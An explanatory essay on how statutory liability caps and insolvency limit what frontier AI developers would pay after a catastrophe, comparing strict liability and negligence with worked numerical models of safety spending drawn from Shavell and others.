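# Judgment-Proof AI Developers and What a Liability Cap Changes

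## Liability caps and judgment-proof firms

A liability cap is a statutory limit on the total damages that a liable party must pay for one incident. A party is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages it might come to owe. Either condition limits what an injurer can lose, and both can apply to the same company. Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would cap what these companies owe after a catastrophe. But a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any of them long before it had paid everyone, so their losses are already limited, and a cap would lower that limit only if it were set below what the company could pay.

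### What tort liability is for

Tort law determines when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of having to pay them deters others by giving them a reason to prevent accidents. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that AI developers already fall under tort law without any new statute, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers at an AI company prompt a new model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines may well have a claim against the company, even though they have no contract with it.

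The strength of the claim depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the trial would be about the company's containment measures. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the owners would have to prove little more than that the worm was the company's and the losses it caused them.

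Negligence is the ordinary rule. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell notes in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Whether building frontier AI belongs in that class is disputed. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because strict liability takes no account of the benefits that a risky model brings to people who never pay the developer for them. Courts may not extend strict liability to frontier AI soon, since van der Merwe and colleagues describe them as quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally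 dangerous activities.

### Care and activity level

An injurer can lower the risk it creates by taking more care or by doing less. Care is spending or effort that makes an accident less likely or less severe, such as a driver slowing down or an AI developer testing a model for dangerous abilities and installing safeguards against misuse. Activity level is how much of the risky activity the injurer does, such as the number of miles driven or powerful models released. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) developed this distinction, which reveals a gap in the negligence rule.

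Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier than the short one. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk. If the driver drives carefully, hardly any court would let a jury find the choice of route negligent, so the driver pays nothing for the added danger. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on those miles and would have to decide whether the view was worth it. A negligence rule can therefore lead people to take the right amount of care but do too much of the activity.

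The line between care and activity is less clear when a company releases an AI model. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot cover some of the worst cases, because no known precaution would have prevented the model from doing something dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent is fair, but it establishes only that a court may treat a release as negligent. It leaves open how readily judges and juries would do so with an AI model whose risks experts disagree about.

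### Where a claim against a company stops

If the owners of the damaged machines win and the company owes more than it has, they generally cannot collect the rest from its shareholders. This is limited liability. As Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. A court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the shareholders, but according to LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, having too little capital is not enough by itself to justify it. No general rule requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry liability insurance, so its shareholders decide how much to put at stake.

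Victims may not get all of the company's own assets either. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in their 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, that in a US bankruptcy people with tort claims rank behind secured lenders and share what remains with the general creditors.

Both works criticize limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that owners who can lose only what they invested will spend too little on precautions, and that hazardous industries will attract too much investment, because a project can benefit its shareholders while doing society more harm than good. They would make shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings. LoPucki, who names AI among the technologies that make the problem worse, would instead remove the protection from owners who control a business. Defenders of limited liability answer that it draws in capital and lets people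 hold small stakes in many companies without monitoring each one. Limited liability remains firmly in place, and Hansmann and Kraakman concede that abolishing it would only raise the ceiling on payment to the point where the shareholders themselves go bankrupt.

### Judgment-proof injurers

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) widened the term "judgment-proof" to cover anyone who cannot pay all of what they owe. That is now the useful sense, though in everyday legal usage the term sometimes means having no assets at all. In Shavell's example, a party with assets of $30,000 might cause an accident and be liable for $100,000. The party will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly as it would treat one for $30,000, because it loses everything it has in both cases. The other $70,000 is a real loss to the victim, but it does not affect what the injurer does beforehand.

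The same holds for companies. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, since most of the possible loss would fall on others (too much activity). If it does build the plant, it may also spend too little on safety (too little care). And if an accident happens, most of the victims' losses go unpaid.

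Shavell shows why a judgment-proof party may not want liability insurance. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets bought full coverage for $100,000 in harm, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward the $70,000 it could not have paid anyway. Some injurers will still buy coverage because they dislike risk, but one that is indifferent to risk will not unless the law requires it.

A party is judgment-proof only in relation to a harm of a given size. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for an ordinary data breach, but it could pay for only a small fraction of the damage from a pandemic, so even rich AI developers can be judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company the financial incentive to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalization. Ramakrishnan likewise writes that paying for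 all the harm in some misuse scenarios would push even the richest developers into insolvency. A 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs lists the judgment-proof problem among the main reasons that frontier AI firms underinvest in safety, along with the race between them and the slowness of regulation.

The theory goes back to J. S. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, and Shavell's 1986 article. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, call Shavell the first to analyze the problem formally. But Shavell himself, in his notes, credits Summers with an earlier model, in which injurers were indifferent to risk and could not buy insurance. Shavell added insurance and separated the decision to engage in an activity from the decision about how much care to take.

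### Caps and the arrangements they resemble

A statutory cap limits what an injurer pays in the same way insolvency does. In both cases, the injurer pays for the whole harm up to some amount, and only that amount when the harm is larger. For this reason, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan put the two in one category in their 2005 paper, *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. They contrast this with an injurer whom victims often fail to identify or sue, whose expected payment falls by the same percentage for small and large harms.

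Liability caps are common in law. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan wrote, the US Oil Pollution Act limited the liability of an onshore facility to $350 million. Florida limited claims against certain government agencies to $100,000 per incident, or to their insurance coverage if that was greater. In 1982, a Florida appeals court held that 65 homeowners harmed by a single incident could recover no more than $100,000 between them, or about $1,540 each. Once claims reach a per-incident cap, additional victims reduce each victim's share without increasing what the defendant owes.

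Immunity and safe harbors often appear in the same bills as caps and are easily confused with them. Immunity removes liability for harm of any size, whereas a cap leaves the injurer to pay in full for any harm smaller than the cap. A safe harbor removes or reduces liability only for those who meet stated conditions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois safe harbor bill, SB 3444, which would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill would not protect a developer that failed these conditions, however large the claim.

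Channeling makes one party solely liable, so victims cannot sue anyone else involved. It determines who pays but does not limit the amount. It can still reduce what victims collect if the liable party has less money than those released from liability. For example, a rule that channeled all claims to a small AI developer would release the far richer cloud company whose computers ran the model.

Nuclear power is the usual model for capping AI liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows this precedent and proposes making the developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic incidents, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. A think-tank paper, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson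 Act, the US statute on nuclear accidents.

### What a cap adds to insolvency

If insolvency already limits what a developer can lose, what does a statutory cap add? Trout takes up the objection that a cap would encourage recklessness, and answers that liability in practice already stops at the solvency of whoever is liable. The remedy Trout proposes is to set the cap well above what developers could be expected to pay and to make them insure. This is a sound reply for that package, but the insurance is what makes the extra money available to victims. A cap at that height, with no duty to insure, would leave them where they were. (Trout gives a separate reason for having some cap, which is that without one the premiums would be prohibitive.)

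Trout also suggests that raising a cap much above a figure such as $200 billion would lead developers to take little additional care and would mainly cause them to reduce their activity. Trout gives no calculation for the figure, and it is best read as a guess about the point at which more liability stops increasing safety spending.

A liability cap has an effect only if it is lower than the payment ceiling, which is the most that claimants could make a firm and its owners lose if there were no cap. Such a cap reduces what the firm pays for every harm larger than the cap, at least where the firm owes damages for the whole harm.

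Shavell's injurer has $30,000 in assets and no insurance, so can pay at most $30,000. A statute that capped damages at $50,000 would make no difference to this injurer, who would run out of money before reaching the cap. A $20,000 cap would reduce the victim's compensation whenever the harm exceeded $20,000. After an accident that did $100,000 of harm, the victim would get $20,000 instead of $30,000. After one that did $25,000 of harm, the victim would again get $20,000, although the injurer had the money to pay in full.

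The same comparison applies to an AI developer, but the numbers are larger and much less certain. Although the statute specifies the cap, the most the developer could pay is an estimate and can differ considerably from the assets on its balance sheet.

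## How to work out what a cap changes

A firm's payment after an accident depends on the harm (h), the payment ceiling (W) and the cap (K). Without a cap, the firm pays for the whole harm if it can, and otherwise pays everything that claimants can reach. It therefore pays min(h, W), the smaller of the two. With a cap, it pays min(h, W, K), the smallest of the three. The effect of the cap is the first payment minus the second.

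This comparison assumes that courts hold the firm liable for the whole harm and that someone knows W. Neither is certain for an AI developer, but it works the same way with estimates of both.

### Caps above the ceiling

A liability cap reduces what a firm pays only if the cap is lower than the most the firm can pay, so a $150 billion cap changes nothing for a firm that can pay at most $100 billion.

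US rules on offshore oil drilling allowed a company's liability cap to be higher than the amount it could pay. When Cohen (2011) examined the rules after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore driller's liability for spill damages at $75 million, but a company could qualify to drill by showing that it could pay as little as $35 million. Cohen gives the example of a driller able to pay $50 million. The cap did not reduce what such a company would pay, and raising it would not have made the company more careful unless the law had also required it to hold more assets or buy insurance.

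The same cap can matter to one firm and not to another. Cohen considered a uniform cap of between $20 billion and $60 billion, based on the damage from Deepwater Horizon. Half of the 32 companies drilling in the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico in 2009 had a market value below $30 billion. If market value is a fair guide to what they could have paid, a $30 billion cap would not have reduced what those 16 companies paid, but it would have protected the larger ones. A single cap for AI developers could likewise be irrelevant to a start-up and valuable to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

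A cap also does nothing if it exceeds the worst harm the firm could cause. Cohen preferred to give each well its own cap, equal to the estimated damage from its worst possible spill, because the driller would then have the same incentives as under unlimited liability. This is a sensible plan for a well, which holds a finite amount of oil, but it is hard to see how a regulator would estimate the worst possible damage from an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

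### Caps below the ceiling

When the cap is lower than the ceiling, its effect depends on the size of the harm:

- If the harm is no larger than K, the cap changes nothing.
- If the harm is between K and W, the cap reduces the payment by h − K.
- If the harm is larger than W, the cap reduces the payment by W − K, however large the harm is.

Take a firm with a payment ceiling of $100 billion and a cap of $20 billion.

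| Harm | Payment without a cap | Payment with a $20 billion cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | None |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |

A cap reduces what victims collect even when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, because a bankrupt firm still pays out what it has. In the last row, the victims of a $500 billion catastrophe would collect 20 cents for each dollar they had lost without the cap, but only 4 cents with it. The firm would keep $80 billion that would otherwise have gone to them.

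Cohen makes a similar mistake in writing that a driller has no reason to prevent a spill that would cost more than it can pay. Such a spill would take everything the driller owns, which gives it a reason to prevent one.

For very large harms, the cap barely changes what victims recover but greatly changes what the firm stands to lose. Oxford Law Blogs cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI developer caused that much harm, an uncapped payment of $100 billion would cover about 0.6 percent of it, and a capped payment of $20 billion about 0.1 percent. Without the cap, however, the firm would have five times as much to lose, and so a much stronger reason to prevent the catastrophe.

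The mistaken rule does hold for an accident already under way. Suppose an escaped computer worm has done $30 billion of damage and will do $50 billion in total unless its developer spends $1 billion to stop it. Without a cap, the developer avoids $20 billion in damages by acting. With the $20 billion cap, it owes $20 billion whether or not it acts, so acting saves it nothing. Once the damage has passed $100 billion, the developer has nothing more to lose under either rule. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (2000), in *Capping Environmental Liability*, point out that after the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the cap, the operator owes nothing more if it lets the accident get worse.

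### Measuring from the right starting point

The cap's effect is easy to overstate, because part of the harm would have gone unpaid anyway. Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated that Canada's cap of C$75 million relieved the nuclear operator Ontario Hydro of 80 percent or more of the expected damage outside its plants. They compared the cap with a system of unlimited liability in which the operator bought insurance for the full amount. That is the right comparison for choosing between those two systems. For an uninsured operator, it overstates the cap's effect by including losses that would have gone unpaid because of insolvency.

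After a $500 billion harm, the firm with the $20 billion cap leaves $480 billion unpaid. It couldn't have paid $400 billion of that even without a cap, so the cap accounts for only the other $80 billion.

Even when its effect is measured correctly, a cap can remove nearly all of what a firm stands to lose. Eberl and Jus's *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk* lists the legal limits on nuclear operators' liability in several countries, and the equity of operators in countries with no legal limit. Equity is a company's assets minus its debts, and gives a rough idea of W. Germany had no cap, and the utility E.ON had equity of €39.6 billion in 2011. France capped liability at €91 million per plant. Under the French cap, a company with E.ON's equity would have had less than 1/400 as much to lose from a disaster at one of its plants.

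### How much a firm spends on care

What a firm would pay after an accident also determines how much it gains by preventing one. Shavell's 1986 model works this out. A firm under strict liability chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If L is the most that the firm can lose in an accident, and the firm is indifferent to risk, it chooses the x that minimizes

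x + p(x)L

The cost to society is x + p(x)h, because somebody bears the whole harm even when the firm does not. The firm will therefore make the best choice for society if L equals h. For a firm with limited assets W and possibly a cap K, L is min(h, W, K).

The firm goes on spending until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar in expected payments:

−p′(x)L = 1

Here p′(x), which is negative, is the change in the probability of an accident for each extra dollar spent on care. When L is smaller, the same reduction in risk is worth less to the firm, so it stops spending sooner. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 at stake, who gains $100 by lowering the risk of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe by the same amount is worth $500 million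 to society. It is worth $100 million to a firm that can pay $100 billion, and $20 million to that firm if its liability is capped at $20 billion.

Shavell proved in 1986 that an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and that beyond a certain point care increases with assets. Miceli and Segerson show with simpler algebra that care increases with assets whenever the injurer cannot pay for the whole harm. A cap limits what a firm can be made to pay in the same way that limited assets do. Under a $20 billion cap, a firm that could pay $100 billion has the same incentive to take care as one that could pay only $20 billion.

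Shavell assumes that care does not use up the assets at stake. This is true of a driver's attention to the road, which costs no money, but an AI developer's safety work uses money that claimants could otherwise have collected. In a 2005 article, Shavell acknowledges that such spending is effectively cheaper for the injurer, but says this effect matters less when accidents are improbable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that the effect would do little to offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes.

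### An example with numbers

Suppose that an AI developer could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. If it spends nothing on care, the probability is 2 percent. Every $500 million it spends cuts the remaining probability by about 63 percent. With x in billions of dollars, this is

p(x) = 0.02 · exp(−x/0.5)

These numbers are invented to show how the model works and are not estimates for any real company. The slope of this curve is p′(x) = −0.04 · exp(−x/0.5), so the firm stops spending when

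0.04 · exp(−x/0.5) · L = 1

Solving for x gives

x = 0.5 · ln(0.04 · L)

as long as L is more than $25 billion. Below that, the formula gives a negative number, and the firm spends nothing.

| Situation | Amount at stake (L) | Spending on care | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $500 billion | $1.50 billion | 0.1% | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion ceiling, no cap | $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $2.5 billion |
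| Same firm, $150 billion cap | $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $2.5 billion |
| Same firm, $50 billion cap | $50 billion | $0.35 billion | 1% | $5 billion |
| Same firm, $20 billion cap | $20 billion | $0 | 2% | $10 billion |

The firm's limited assets already make it spend less than half of what it should, and the catastrophe is five times as likely as it would be with the best level of care. The $20 billion cap quadruples that probability. In this example, the cap adds more expected harm ($7.5 billion) than the firm's limited assets do ($2 billion), even though the catastrophe is far too large for the firm to pay for. The $150 billion cap has no effect.

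Safety spending comes out of the firm's own assets, but accounting for that would change very little here. Without a cap, the firm would spend about $1 million less out of $690 million.

The zero in the last row depends on the shape of the curve. With $20 billion at stake, the first dollar spent on care saves only 80 cents in expected payments, so the firm spends nothing on care. Shavell's 2005 version of the model assumes that the first small amount of care is extremely effective, so the firm always takes some. A real developer would also take precautions that were nearly free or that its customers demanded. The example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

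When a precaution is all or nothing, a small change in a cap can determine whether someone takes it. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 2.49 lowers the probability of a harm of 100 from 15 percent to 10 percent. Someone with 50 at stake saves 2.5 in expected payments, just enough to justify the precaution, while someone with 20 at stake saves only 1 and will not take it. A cap of 49 would reduce the first person's saving to 2.45, so they would give up the precaution too.

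On this curve, doubling the amount at stake always adds about $350 million in safety spending and halves the probability of a catastrophe. For a firm able to pay $400 billion, raising a cap from $200 billion to $400 billion would therefore reduce the risk from 0.25 percent to 0.125 percent. Trout suggests in the 2024 proposal for AI liability that a cap much above $200 billion would produce little extra care. That could still be right, but only if additional safety spending stops working sooner than this curve assumes.

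If the possible harm were $16 trillion, the best amount to spend on care in this example would be about $3.2 billion, but a firm with a $100 billion ceiling would still spend $0.69 billion. Liability would make the firm spend more only if the law put more of its money at stake, for instance by requiring insurance from a company that charged safer developers less.

The model is most relevant to harm suffered by strangers. Shavell points out that customers who know about a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without liability. People whose machines are damaged by someone else's AI model have no such influence. Trout's 2025 article cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of the model's basic effect. But developers also respond to competition, overconfidence and the wish to survive as a company, which the model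 leaves out.

### Whether to go ahead at all

A cap can also change which projects a firm undertakes. In Shavell's 1986 article, a risk-neutral firm goes ahead with a project if its benefit exceeds the firm's spending on care plus its expected payments, x + p(x)L. The project is worthwhile for society only if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)h.

In the AI example, the firm without a cap expects to pay $0.69 billion for care and $0.5 billion in damages, a total of about $1.2 billion. With the $20 billion cap, it spends nothing on care and expects to pay $0.4 billion in damages. Suppose releasing a new model would earn the firm $1 billion before these costs, leaving aside any earnings that claimants could seize. The firm would release the model only with the cap, and the public would then face a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe.

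Now suppose the model would earn $5 billion, so the firm would release it with or without the cap. Without the cap, the release is worthwhile for society, since care and expected harm together cost $3.2 billion. With the cap, the firm takes no care and the expected harm rises to $10 billion, so the same release does more harm than good. A cap can therefore do damage even when it doesn't change the decision to release the model.

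A cap can also make the firm prefer the more dangerous of two projects. Suppose one has a 10 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm and the other has a 0.4 percent chance of causing $500 billion. Both have an expected harm of $2 billion, and the firm expects to pay all of it for the first project. For the second, it expects to pay $400 million without a cap and $80 million with one. Insolvency already reduces what the firm expects to pay for rare catastrophes relative to more frequent accidents, and the cap reduces it further. Eberl and Jus explain that even a risk-averse company may seek risk when others will bear its largest losses, and that a legal limit on liability below its equity strengthens this tendency.

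Greenstone (2010), in *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills*, told Congress that the $75 million cap on drillers' liability in effect subsidized drilling in the places where spills would do the most damage. An oil company deciding where to drill would count no more than $75 million in economic damages from a spill, even near a coast where the damages could be billions. Greenstone recommended removing the cap or raising it substantially, and making companies prove that they had insurance or other means of paying, so that they could not avoid the higher liability by splitting into smaller firms.

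Caps are often meant to encourage investment. Heyes and Liston-Heyes quote a Canadian utility executive who said in 1994 that the company would not have built its Point Lepreau nuclear station without a cap. Trout argues similarly that AI's possible benefits to society justify keeping developers' insurance premiums affordable. If the AI model that earns its developer $1 billion were worth another $20 billion to everyone else, releasing it would be worthwhile even with an expected harm of $10 billion.

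But a subsidy could get such a model released with less expected harm than a cap. Without the cap, the developer falls only about $200 million short of covering its costs. If the government paid it slightly more than that, the developer would release the model and still have a reason to spend $690 million on safety. The expected harm would be $2.5 billion, compared with $10 billion under the cap.

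## How the answer depends on the liability rule and the kind of safety spending

The calculations so far assume strict liability and care that makes an accident less likely. Under a negligence rule, the same cap may leave care unchanged or cut it abruptly. The cap can also cut care abruptly under strict liability, when that care limits the damage an accident does.

### A threshold under negligence

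Shavell's 1986 model assumes that courts set due care, the amount that negligence law requires, at the level that is best for society, x*. The firm can spend x* and owe nothing after an accident, or it can spend less and risk losing L, the most it can lose. If it chooses to be negligent, it faces the same costs as under strict liability and takes the same care, x_L. It therefore takes due care when

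x* ≤ x_L + p(x_L)L

Shavell proves in Proposition 1(b) that, under a negligence rule, a firm will take due care even when its assets are somewhat below the harm. If its assets exactly equaled the harm, it would spend x* under strict liability and also expect to pay p(x*)h in damages. Under negligence, spending x* removes the damages. Due care is therefore clearly cheaper than being negligent, and it remains cheaper if the firm's assets are slightly smaller.

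In the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe, due care costs 0.5 · ln(20), or about $1.5 billion. A negligent firm spends 0.5 · ln(0.04L), with L in billions of dollars, and on that example's probability curve its expected damages are then always $0.5 billion. Due care is the cheaper choice when

0.5 · ln(0.04L) + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 · ln(20)

ln(0.04L) ≥ ln(20) − 1

L ≥ 500/e ≈ 184

The firm therefore takes full care once it has about $184 billion at stake.

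With no cap, a firm that could pay $900 billion has the whole $500 billion harm at stake and takes due care. With a $200 billion cap, being negligent would cost it $1.54 billion ($1.04 billion in care and $0.5 billion in expected damages). Due care costs slightly less, at $1.5 billion, so the firm still takes it. With a $150 billion cap, being negligent costs only $1.4 billion ($0.9 billion in care and $0.5 billion in expected damages). The firm therefore cuts its safety spending from $1.5 billion to $0.9 billion, and the catastrophe becomes more than three times as likely.

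| Amount at stake | Care under strict liability | Probability | Care under negligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $1.50 billion | 0.1% | $1.50 billion | 0.1% |
| $200 billion | $1.04 billion | 0.25% | $1.50 billion | 0.1% |
| $150 billion | $0.90 billion | 0.33% | $0.90 billion | 0.33% |
| $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $0.69 billion | 0.5% |

On this curve, the threshold is about 37 percent of the harm, which would be $5.9 trillion for a $16 trillion catastrophe. A firm that can pay only $100 billion is already below it, so negligence does not make the firm any more careful, and a lower cap reduces its care just as it would under strict liability. The negligence rule can therefore make up for a moderate shortfall in what a firm can pay, but not for a very large one.

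The careful firm pays its victims nothing, with or without a cap. It would therefore release any model that earned it more than $1.5 billion, although care and expected harm together cost society $2 billion.

### What courts would have to get right

Ramakrishnan uses the threshold argument against strict liability for frontier AI. Under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy, but the lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability.

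Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. The risk of that harm is 2 percent if the developer does nothing. A basic safety program costs $10 million and lowers the risk to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programs, depending on how closely courts' findings track the reductions in risk.

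The numbers support only part of this conclusion. If courts require the comprehensive program, the developer can comply for $200 million, or choose the basic program and expect to pay $60 million ($10 million for safety and $50 million in damages). A developer that is indifferent to risk would choose the basic program, as it would under strict liability. It would prefer the comprehensive program only if it had at least about $30 billion at stake. But if courts required only the advanced program, the developer would adopt it, because complying would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay under the basic program. A less demanding standard can therefore lead a firm that cannot pay for the harm to take more care.

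Courts can also misjudge whether a developer was careful. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a serious crime, courts should let a jury infer negligence or make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. This would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside the company, but it would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If a developer that had taken due care still had an 80 percent chance of losing in court, the threshold in the $500 billion example would rise from $184 billion to about $295 billion, and a $200 billion cap would then reduce care.

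Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent injurer may escape liability on causation grounds by showing that the accident would have happened even with due care. This reduces its expected damages to [p(x) − p(x*)]L. Under the $200 billion cap, a firm that spends $1.04 billion on care faces a 0.25 percent chance of catastrophe, of which 0.1 percentage points would remain even with due care. It therefore expects to pay $0.3 billion in damages instead of $0.5 billion, for a total cost of $1.34 billion. That is less than the cost of due care, so the firm chooses the same level of care as it would under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that the threshold disappears under this version of negligence when care only lowers the probability of an accident and does not reduce the assets available to pay damages.

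This makes the threshold much less dependable for AI. After an attack carried out with a model's help, a developer with weak safeguards could argue that the attacker would have got past better ones. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, favor making a negligent injurer pay the harm multiplied by the probability that negligence caused it. In the example, that probability is 60 percent, so the firm would owe $300 billion after a catastrophe. That is still more than the cap, so the firm would lose the full $200 billion every time, and due care would again be cheaper.

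### Spending that limits the damage

Some precautions make an accident less likely, and others make it less severe. For example, an AI developer can filter out requests for help with cyberattacks, which mostly lowers the probability of an attack. The ability to shut down a deployed model quickly limits the damage once an attack has begun.

*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that a firm with limited liability treats the two kinds of care differently. When care lowers only the size of the harm, the firm takes either the best level of care or none, even under strict liability. As with the escaped worm, the firm saves nothing by reducing a harm that will still exceed what it can lose. It benefits only if it brings the harm below that limit, and then it has the right incentives because it pays for all the remaining harm.

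Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of spreading through other companies' systems and doing $150 billion of damage. A basic shutdown system costs $200 million and would limit the damage to $100 billion. A better system costs $500 million and would limit it to $50 billion. The table shows the cost of the system plus expected damages for a firm that could pay for all the harm, first without a cap and then with an $80 billion cap.

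| System | Cost to the firm without a cap | Cost with an $80 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Basic | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Better | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

Without a cap, the firm buys the better system, which is also best for society. With the cap, it buys nothing. The basic system is never its cheapest choice, whatever the cap. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the condition for full care as

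L ≥ h(x*) + x*/p

which here is $50 billion + $0.5 billion/0.01, or $100 billion. The $80 billion cap is well above the $50 billion of damage that would occur with the better system in place, yet it still removes the reason to buy that system. Comparing a cap only with the harm expected from a well-run company would miss this effect.

A negligence rule lowers the threshold to x*/p, or $50 billion, so the firm would buy the better system despite the $80 billion cap. The threshold stays the same even if the firm is liable only for the damage caused by not having that system. That damage is $100 billion, which is more than the cap, so the firm could not reduce its payment by showing that the other $50 billion would have happened anyway.

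In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) compare the two kinds of care for an injurer with assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 120. If less care doubles the harm to 240, the injurer's expected liability stays at 10. If it instead doubles the probability, expected liability rises to 20. Either way, expected harm rises from 12 to 24.

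In a similar AI example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. One creates a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but creates a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, if the safer release counted as due care, a developer with $900 billion at stake would save $9 billion in expected damages by choosing that release. A $100 billion cap would reduce that saving to $1 billion.

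A firm that can take both kinds of care may replace one with the other. For example, the developer from the earlier example, facing a $500 billion catastrophe under strict liability, might be able to buy a $0.5 billion shutdown system that would limit the harm to $100 billion. The best plan for society is to buy the system and spend $0.69 billion on prevention. Without a cap, a firm able to pay $900 billion would follow that plan. With a $200 billion cap, the plan still costs the firm $1.69 billion, including expected damages, but the firm can lower that total to $1.54 billion by skipping the shutdown system and spending $1.04 billion on prevention.

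The cap therefore makes this firm spend more on prevention. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the catastrophe would be five times as large, so the expected harm rises from $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion. Looking only at spending on misuse filters would give the false impression that the cap had made the developer safer.

### When firms spend too much on care

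Judgment-proof firms can also take more care than is efficient. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that this can happen under strict liability when a firm pays for care out of the assets that claimants would otherwise receive. Miceli and Segerson explain that a dollar of care costs such a firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at care level x.

For the large developer in the example, each dollar of care costs the firm 99.9 cents at the best level of care. The firm would spend too much only if its assets were between about $501.0 billion and $501.5 billion, and the excess would be at most about $500,000. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) similarly finds that, for firms in general, overspending requires quite specific assumptions and is likely to be too small to matter even when those assumptions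 hold.

The effect could matter for a start-up with a high chance of causing an accident about as large as its assets. For example, a start-up might have $110 million and an AI product that could do $100 million of harm. The probability of that harm is 50 percent if the start-up spends nothing on safety, and every $20 million it spends reduces the probability by about 63 percent. The efficient amount to spend is $18.3 million, but the start-up would spend about $20.2 million.

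A low enough cap removes the discount. If the law limits damages to $80 million and the start-up can still pay that much after its safety spending, another dollar of care no longer reduces what claimants receive. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest therefore treat a statutory cap as a case in which the firm pays for care and damages from separate funds. The start-up would cut its safety spending to $13.9 million, and the probability of an accident would rise from about 18 percent to 25 percent. A cap would have to be set very precisely to correct the overspending without cutting care too far.

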